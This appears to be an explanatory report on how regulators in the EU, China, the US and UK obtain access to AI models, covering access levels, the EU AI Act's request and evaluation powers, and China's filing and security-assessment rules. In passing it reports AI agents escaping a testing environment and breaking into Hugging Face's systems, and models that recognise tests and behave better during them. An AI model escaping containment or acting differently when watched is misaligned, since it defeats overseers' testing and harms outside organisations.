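# Legal powers compelling AI developers to disclose models to regulators

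## What it means to disclose a model to a regulator

A developer discloses an AI model to a regulator when it gives a public authority information about the model, or access to the model itself, so that officials can check what it can do and whether the developer has followed the rules. The European Union can demand access by law, China makes filing and testing a condition of offering a service to the public, and the United States and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

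"Access" to a model can mean access to very little of it or to nearly all of it. A model is what training produces. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes it from a system, which is the model together with the interface, safety filters and data connections that a company builds around it. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

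Ordinary customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), sending inputs to the developer's servers and getting outputs back without access to the weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone, including a regulator, can then download and test these open-weight models. Disputes about disclosure therefore mostly concern closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and models of either kind before their release.

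### What a developer can hand over

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model can help people carry out cyberattacks. The developer could disclose about half a dozen kinds of material, from documents up to the model's weights.

Documents and test results are the easiest things for a developer to disclose. The regulator learns from them whether the developer tested for hacking skill, how it did so and what it found. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of detail, from yes-or-no assurances about internal tests to full reports with transcripts. Its example of a minimal disclosure is OpenAI's assurance to METR, an organisation that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Even with a full report, the regulator is relying on the developer's word.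 A developer can also report only the results it got with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it is once an attacker has bypassed them.

A regulator with ordinary API access can run its own tests. For example, it can ask the model a few hundred times to find the flaw in a piece of software and count the successes. If the model declines, the regulator cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or has merely learned to refuse, and a cap on queries may keep the sample too small to support firm conclusions. Outside authorities often start with only this level of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs and needs the developer's cooperation for any deeper access.

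In a safeguards-reduced model, the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters, so the regulator can measure abilities they would otherwise hide. These are roughly the abilities a criminal would get by defeating the safeguards. The tester still sees only outputs, but this model is much more dangerous to share than the ordinary one because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious tester could use it to help mount a real cyberattack.

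Internal access lets the regulator watch the model compute. Officials might read the raw chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers) and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network. They might also change these partway through a run. Lawyers call this inspecting and modifying the "system state". In the cyberattack case it helps with an awkward possibility, that a model which failed the hacking test was holding back. Models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the case that testers need activations to catch this, because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its notes. (Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has some interest in the answer.)

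Source code is the set of programs that train and run the model. A regulator can use it to check whether every product has the filter that is supposed to block hacking requests. The code is less useful for assessing whether the model itself can hack, because the network it describes has no abilities without the weights. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the European Commission's access to models, mentions only APIs and source code by name.

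Finally, a regulator with full use of the weights can repeat nearly all the technical tests above without asking for anything more. It can also train the model further on hacking material (fine-tuning) to see how much more dangerous it becomes. This test matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them could do the same.

This order is only rough. A regulator that has a model's weights still needs documents and interviews to learn whether the developer watches its customers' accounts for criminals, or who inside the company may use a model before launch. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, since a model that no outsider has used can still cause harm. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared different kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and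 Compute. But How Much?* and found that the deepest access is not always the most useful.

Specialists distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of what lies behind them, and white-box access gives the full view. These terms are useful, but "white-box" is used inconsistently, so two officials could agree to it and mean quite different things. Hurel and colleagues include the weights and the training data in white-box access. Charnock and colleagues define it by what the tester can do (read activations, fine-tune freely) and note that a developer can provide it while keeping the weights on its own servers.

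### Inspecting weights and receiving a copy

Access to weights can mean that officials visit the developer's offices, run experiments on its machines and leave with only their notes, or that the developer sends them a copy of the weights to run on their own hardware.

A regulator that holds a copy of the model can work independently of the developer. It can test for as long as it likes, run tests it would rather the developer did not see, and return to the same version a year later, when the developer has replaced it. But copies leak, and nobody can recall a leaked one. The usual example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta did not restrict access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak followed loose distribution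 to researchers, whereas governments have long experience of guarding secrets and a security agency's laboratory would control access more tightly. Still, it partly explains why developers are reluctant to hand over copies.

Inspection on the premises greatly reduces that risk, but the host may set the terms. In July 2026 news broke that autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, which the parties had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and in that respect had less access than a paying customer gets through an API. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. I think these limits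 came from the terms of the inspection, not its location.

The terms were the weakness, and an inspector with a legal right to choose the questions could do far better in the same rooms.

One intermediate option is for a developer to offer internal tests through a special API, so that the weights never leave its servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They add that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors and potential buyers.

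### Powers, conditions and agreements

What a regulator sees depends as well on why the developer is cooperating.

A legal power lets an authority order disclosure, much as a tax inspector can order a firm to produce its books. The developer does not have to disclose its model until it receives an order, and then it must comply or face a penalty. When the European Commission requests access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, it must state its legal basis and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Because the authority has to start the process, it must know what to ask for and employ people who can understand what the developer provides.

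When disclosure is a condition of market entry, the developer is responsible for bringing its model to the regulator. In most countries, drug makers must likewise submit evidence and wait for approval before selling a medicine. The regulator doesn't have to issue an order, and delay hurts the developer more than the officials. But the condition applies only to developers that want to enter the market, so a company that keeps a model for its own use may never have to disclose it.

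An agreement binds a developer only because the developer signed it. This is the weakest of the arrangements in law, but it can lead to a good deal of disclosure. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US government announcement of May 2026, reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that government testers have evaluated unreleased state-of-the-art models. A company that helped write the terms may well show a government laboratory things it would contest having to show a regulator.

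### The four bodies and how they got here

In the EU, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Before August 2026, the Office could only engage with developers informally (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since then, it has been able to compel them.

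The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of public-facing AI services. It runs two filing procedures. The algorithm filing registers algorithms that can influence public opinion. The generative AI filing, which covers public services that produce text, images and similar content, is stricter and includes a security assessment and testing by the authorities.

The American and British bodies are testers more than regulators, and neither can order a developer to hand anything over. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

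The main dates run as follows.

- March 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect, and algorithm filing begins. ChatGPT is still eight months away.
- August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI services take effect.
- November 2023: the British institute starts evaluating frontier models, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, to apply in stages. In the same month the US body that later became CAISI announces its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI has since renegotiated both, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports.
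- February 2025: the UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models start to apply, a year ahead of the powers to enforce them.
- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- August 2026: the AI Office's powers begin on the 2nd. Detailed rules on access, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), enter into force on the 10th and cover everything from APIs to weights. On the 24th the Office sends developers its first formal requests for information, an event that Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, treats as the end of a grace period.

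### Three questions for comparing them

The arrangements may not cover models that developers have not released. Most EU duties depend on "placing on the market", meaning that a company first makes the model available in the EU, and China's filing rules concern services to the public. But a developer may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a testing environment.

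If a power to compel disclosure covers a model's weights, it matters a great deal whether officials may only inspect them where they are held or may also take a copy away.

Depending on the country, a developer that refuses to disclose a model to a regulator may be fined, lose the right to launch it, or face no legal consequence.

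## The EU AI Act and the case for access on demand

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on voluntary cooperation. It received information from developers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which were meant to improve how companies assess and reduce the risks of their models. Most leading developers cooperated, but some other companies did not respond. When the Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, the recipients included developers that had not published the training data summary the Act requires, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, explained this in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

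A company can stop making voluntary disclosures at any time, whether they concern copyright or cyberattacks, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stop.

Supporters of a legal power also worry that developers will stop cooperating voluntarily when their cooperation is most needed. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports an interview in which Virkkunen said that some companies are under pressure in a hard global race, and that there is a clear danger they will release products they have not tested enough. If she is right, a developer will be least willing to open a model to officials in the weeks before a launch, when a bad finding would do it the most harm but would also be most useful. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who said that even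 staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace of change. A safety team in that position might welcome an outside order that its own managers could not overrule.

The other half of the case is that a regulator that sees only what a developer chooses to show it has to take the developer's word on the claims it is supposed to check. In November 2026 three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) made this complaint about the AI Act in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. A statutory power would spare officials from having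 to accept a developer's terms, as the researchers who visited OpenAI had to.

A law also covers companies that have not made voluntary commitments. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code for model developers. Virkkunen told interviewers that several Chinese companies were among those that had received binding requests.

A reasonable objection is that a company that fears a fine will send its answers through its lawyers, and officials may learn less from them than from an engineer speaking freely. The Commission seems to accept some of this. The AI Office describes dialogue as its preferred first tool and may turn to its formal powers where talks fail, according to the WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. There is little evidence yet on whether the threat of formal action makes companies more or less candid in those talks, though the unanswered copyright questions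 suggest that some companies need the threat.

### What developers already have to disclose

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it developed the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

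The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

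Most large developers meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

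A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company will test for dangerous abilities, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable. The AI Office receives it unredacted. The framework must also identify who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. An official can then see whom to question when something goes wrong.

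The company then submits a Model Report for each model by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, its expected behaviour, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one on time.

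Signatories also promise to have qualified outsiders test their systemic-risk models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search turns up no one suitable. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is deeper access than many outside testers get today.

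The AI Office starts with a good deal of information about a signatory's model, but nearly all of it is the developer's own account, and the outside evaluators work by arrangement with the developer. The formal powers are for cases where the Office doubts this information.

Companies that do not sign still have the legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories greater trust and warns non-signatories to expect more requests and to supply more detail.

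### Requests for information

If a Model Report concludes that a new model would give hackers little help and the AI Office is not convinced, it can start by requesting information under Article 91 (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The Commission may ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. In this case it might ask for full transcripts of the hacking tests, the runs the company left out of its report, and the results with the safeguards switched off.

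The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. "Any additional information" can include new answers written in response to the request as well as existing documents. The main limit on this power is that the information must be necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

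The Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer one, the Commission can escalate by issuing a second request, according to Euractiv, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. A company can therefore gain some time by not replying to the first request, but giving a misleading answer would be unwise.

The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which may ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. The panel must give proper reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work.

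Before sending a request or asking for access to a model, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. For dialogues about access, the Act lists the subjects: the company's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk, and its other procedures for reducing that risk. These talks resemble the compliance dialogues of the first year, except that the Act provides for them and they can lead directly to an order. The Office decides whether to hold them, so a company cannot insist on them to delay matters. They also help officials who do not yet know what to ask for. For example, a short meeting with the people who built the hacking tests could spare officials months of requesting the wrong files.

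### When the Office may test a model itself

If documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows this for either of two purposes.

One reason the AI Office may evaluate a model is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office therefore has to ask for information first and find the answers insufficient. This protects companies from speculative inspections, but a company can also delay that finding by answering slowly and at great length.

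The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This applies only to models with systemic risk, but the Article does not require the Office to request information first. If a model already on the market were found to be breaking into hospital networks, for example, the Office could test it without first asking the developer for documents.

The Act singles out one trigger for a risk investigation, a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and must set out the facts and its reasons. The Office doesn't have to evaluate the model after an alert, and it can investigate without one, since the Article allows investigations "in particular following" an alert. The alert is useful mostly because it puts a warning from 60 independent experts on record, so officials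 who did nothing would be expected to explain why.

The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which in early August 2026 described the panel's first meeting as recent.

Whatever the purpose, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but consulting it may delay the work and gives 27 governments a chance to object before the Commission starts testing a model that many of their companies use.

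### The access decision

The Act itself says little about what access involves. The detail is in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026.

Under the regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, as well as the time limit. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and can range from an API to the weights. The Commission may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it gets through in a given time). These standards can prevent a developer from granting access to a model but letting officials send it only 50 queries a day. The regulation also prevents this by forbidding technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

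In the hacking case, the decision might require access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards and a visible chain of thought, at a rate of several thousand queries an hour. The Commission would have to explain why the evaluation needed each of these. A more precise decision leaves a company less to argue about later, so writing a good one takes considerable technical skill.

The Commission sets the time limit for providing access case by case, since the regulation gives no standard number of days. It takes into account the interests of those affected and the needs of the investigation, and the provider must grant access "without undue delay" within that limit. The period starts on the next working day. A company that wants longer must apply before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission then considers whether those reasons are well supported and whether the delay would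 harm the investigation. This flexibility is useful because connecting officials to an existing API might take an afternoon, while building a secure room for them might take months. It could also lead to disputes, because nobody yet knows what the Commission regards as a normal deadline.

The Commission may require a developer to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power would be hard to obtain by agreement. Developers routinely log what users send to their models. If officials tested a model with logging on, the company could read their questions, work out what they suspected and train the next version to do well on those questions. With logging off, the Commission can keep its tests secret and reuse them.

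Turning off the logs creates a security risk, most obviously with a safeguards-reduced model. Developers also use logs to notice when someone has stolen a tester's password. Without them, a criminal who got into an official's account could use a dangerous model with nobody at the company watching. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to compromise, for instance by letting the developer record when an account is in use but not what it sends. Verifying that the logs are off is harder. Unless officials can inspect the servers, they have to trust the developer, which brings back a little of the dependence that the power was meant to end.

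The regulation also covers information that a developer supplies continuously through an API. The Commission decides how and for how long the developer must supply it, after inviting the developer to suggest another method. An authority could use this to follow a problem as it develops, without asking for a new report every month.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, or through ordinary EU procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is probably the quickest way.

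Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to AI companies. These include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other provider. The Commission must also consider the expert's earlier Commission appointments, presumably because someone who depends on it for income may be too eager to please it. The expert signs a declaration of interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

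A strict reading of the 12-month test would exclude much of the field, because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models, Apollo Research among them, got it by working for the companies that make them. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified evaluators thin. But the regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts "into account". The Commission could therefore appoint an organisation that had tested a rival's model six months earlier, if it was willing to defend the choice. It will probably have to do so or rely on academics with less experience of the newest models.

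Developers worry that experts could leak secrets or be biased. Experts must commit to confidentiality and proper security protocols, and the Commission must check beforehand that they have such protocols or can use someone else's. A developer that doubts an expert's independence or competence can send the Commission reasoned observations but cannot veto the appointment. To get an expert removed, the observations must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. A lower standard would have given companies an easy way to stall an evaluation.

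### Ordering a change

If the experts find that the model is good at hacking, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the provider take measures to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It therefore needs the access power to make these requests, as well as to collect evidence for fines.

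The Office may again hold a structured dialogue first. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct and the case is settled without a finding that they broke the rules. Under the AI Act, the company might agree to block certain requests and let an outside laboratory retest the model in six months. If it broke its promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

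Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, warned on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His warning followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. Regnier said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." A recall is easier to picture for a closed model, which the developer can switch off, than for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

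### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, dates the first requests to 24 August. Some outlets give 29 August, but Virkkunen had publicly confirmed the requests by the 26th. That day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported more than 30 recipients across the United States, Europe and Asia.

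More than 30 of the companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, online and physically, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

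The question about evaluators is a sensible place to start. Under the code, developers promise evaluators "adequate" access, but in practice this can amount to very little, and the Office would have trouble discovering that from the developers' own Model Reports.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but she said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Office had already been in close dialogue with some. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had asked them for information after judging the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. This is the best evidence so far for the Commission's side of the argument. Both companies had signed the code and were in talks with the Commission by the end of July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with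 OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, yet the Office still found that it needed to compel them.

Accounts differ on whether the two companies received a separate set of questions in October or were still dealing with August's, but the Commission had certainly sent a further round by November. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission said it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are much more specific than the August ones, as one would hope if the Commission had read the first answers.

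No access decision under Article 92 has been reported since. In early December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays this from Bloomberg, along with a report that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission can request access without first opening proceedings. Its officials are now deciding whether the written answers are enough, and a compliance evaluation depends on that judgment.

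It is too early to call this approach timid. The powers are four months old, both companies replied, and a regulator that demanded a model's weights before reading the paperwork would probably end up in court. But the power to demand access to the model itself remains untested, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to an order to turn off its logs.

### Whether the Office has enough people

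The most common criticism of the AI Office is that it has too few staff for its powers. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Two days later, Soares reported a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in the whole Office, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Virkkunen has since told the European Parliament that the safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Agence Europe).

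Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the compliance and safety teams, and everyone in those teams worked only on general-purpose models, the total would be about 110.

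The EU AI Office has struggled to hire for some time. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the British institute, AISI, which had started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November of that year the Office planned to recruit another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement of the Act. The Office needs the same people for these extra duties and for supervising models.

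The staff shortage affects some powers more than others. Requesting information takes the regulator little work, since the company does most of it in answering. Reviewing the answers is harder. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. More than 30 companies replied to the first requests, so there is roughly one person per company, while the larger developers can assign a whole legal department. Touzet recommends concentrating on the few companies that build the most capable models. That seems right, even if some smaller developers' answers will go unchecked for a long time.

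Evaluations need scarcer skills, but the Office has some help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in model testing and evaluation, and it can call on the Scientific Panel. It has also asked evaluators about their experience ahead of a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. A mixed team of officials and outside experts could probably examine one or two models thoroughly in a year. It could not keep up with every important release, so when several companies launch models in the same month, the Office will have to choose which to examine.

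Using the powers is also politically risky. Soares recounts that when Brussels fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the Office would want to evaluate are American. More staff would not remove that pressure, but officials who could defend every part of an access decision would be better able to resist it.

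## China's filing system and the case for review before release

The EU's AI Office has to choose which models to examine, and the public will usually already be using a model when the Office chooses it. In China, a company must submit a chatbot to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public, and in practice cannot launch it until the CAC is satisfied.

China issued its Interim Measures on generative AI services in July 2023. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official press Q&A republished by the Fushun government, an unnamed official said the Measures were introduced because generative AI had spread false information, infringed personal data rights, weakened data security and produced biased results. The official also presented the Measures as a way to implement older laws on cybersecurity and data, and promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision that would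 vary with the type of service.

Those reasons would equally justify inspections after launch. The argument for checking beforehand has to be pieced together, but it is a good one. A popular chatbot can reach millions of people in its first week, and a later fine doesn't help someone who has already followed its bad medical advice. Before launch, the developer can fix the same fault with only some retraining and a delay, and it has a strong incentive to answer officials quickly. Officials also check every new service, so they don't need grounds for suspicion to examine one.

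Review before launch also suits the way China already regulates the internet. Article 9 of the Measures makes the company that runs a chatbot responsible, as the producer, for what the chatbot writes, much as a publisher is responsible for a book. The drawback is that officials can use the review to stop a chatbot from criticising the government as well as from leaking personal data.

### Three procedures with similar names

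The oldest procedure is the algorithm filing, which dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to China's AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Only services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation" have to file, which roughly means services that can influence what many people think or get them to act together. In January 2023 separate rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices and images, extended the duty to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

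A company makes its algorithm filing online within 10 working days of starting the service, so the filing does not delay the launch. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication. Article 25 of the 2022 rules gives the authorities 30 working days to accept a complete filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality.

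The generative AI filing is much harder. Its legal basis is one sentence in Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Providers of generative services that can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and complete the 2022 algorithm filing. The text therefore sends companies back to the old procedure, but in practice the CAC built a second one beside it. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

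This second filing generally applies to every generative AI service open to the public, including those offered through an API, and may extend to some products meant only for businesses. It does not apply to a model that a company never offers to the public. The company submits its own security assessment, its user service agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The attachments do not include the model's weights. The provincial office of the CAC passes the application to the national office, which publishes the names and numbers of the services it accepts.

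The Measures set no time limit for this review. A company whose model doesn't meet the requirements adjusts it and tries again, and one lawyer pointed out that it isn't really possible to fail. But some companies could repeat this process for a long time, and for a start-up with only enough money for a year, that is not very different from failing.

The third procedure, registration, is for products built on a model that someone else has already filed. A travel agency that uses a filed model in its booking assistant, for example, registers the assistant with the local CAC office and does not have to file the model again. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest official notice on filings, requires products already online to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. The notice gives no review time for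 registration. Officials have less to check because the model has already been through the longer review, but the travel agency's own instructions and data could still make the assistant behave in ways that nobody saw when the model was filed.

### What the security assessment measures

Article 17 does not explain what a security assessment should contain. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard replaced TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the same standards committee, and kept most of its numbers.

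The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so it does not bind companies as a law does. Most of its numbers are in an appendix "for reference", and only a few, such as the 90 percent pass mark for a model's answers, are in the main text. Companies follow it anyway. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, on the 2024 version, explains that some Chinese standards are industry advice while others express the regulator's wishes, and that companies widely obey the second kind even when they have no legal force. According to its introduction, the new standard supports filing, registration and testing. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

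The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight political and public-order risks, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses like medical information.

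A hypothetical start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch Lychee, a chatbot that writes in Chinese and English.

The assessment begins with Lychee's training data. Before taking text from a website, the company must sample it, and if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it cannot use the site. After collecting the text, it samples again with the same limit, then filters everything it has kept. It also needs licences for open datasets, contracts for data it bought, consent from people whose personal information appears, and a record of permission from any users whose conversations it trains on.

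Next the company builds its test materials. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help filter training data and catch forbidden user requests. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses how to fill the rest. It also writes at least 2,000 general test questions covering all 31 risks, at least 500 questions that Lychee should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not. It must update all these questions at least once a month.

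The company then samples its data and Lychee's answers. In the table, a "clean" item is one free of the listed risks.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to general questions, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
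| Answers to general questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

If the reviewers find 87 bad answers among Lychee's 1,000, it passes with 91.3 percent. The test covers what the standard calls model-generated content, the model's direct output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass by putting a strong filter in front of a weak model.

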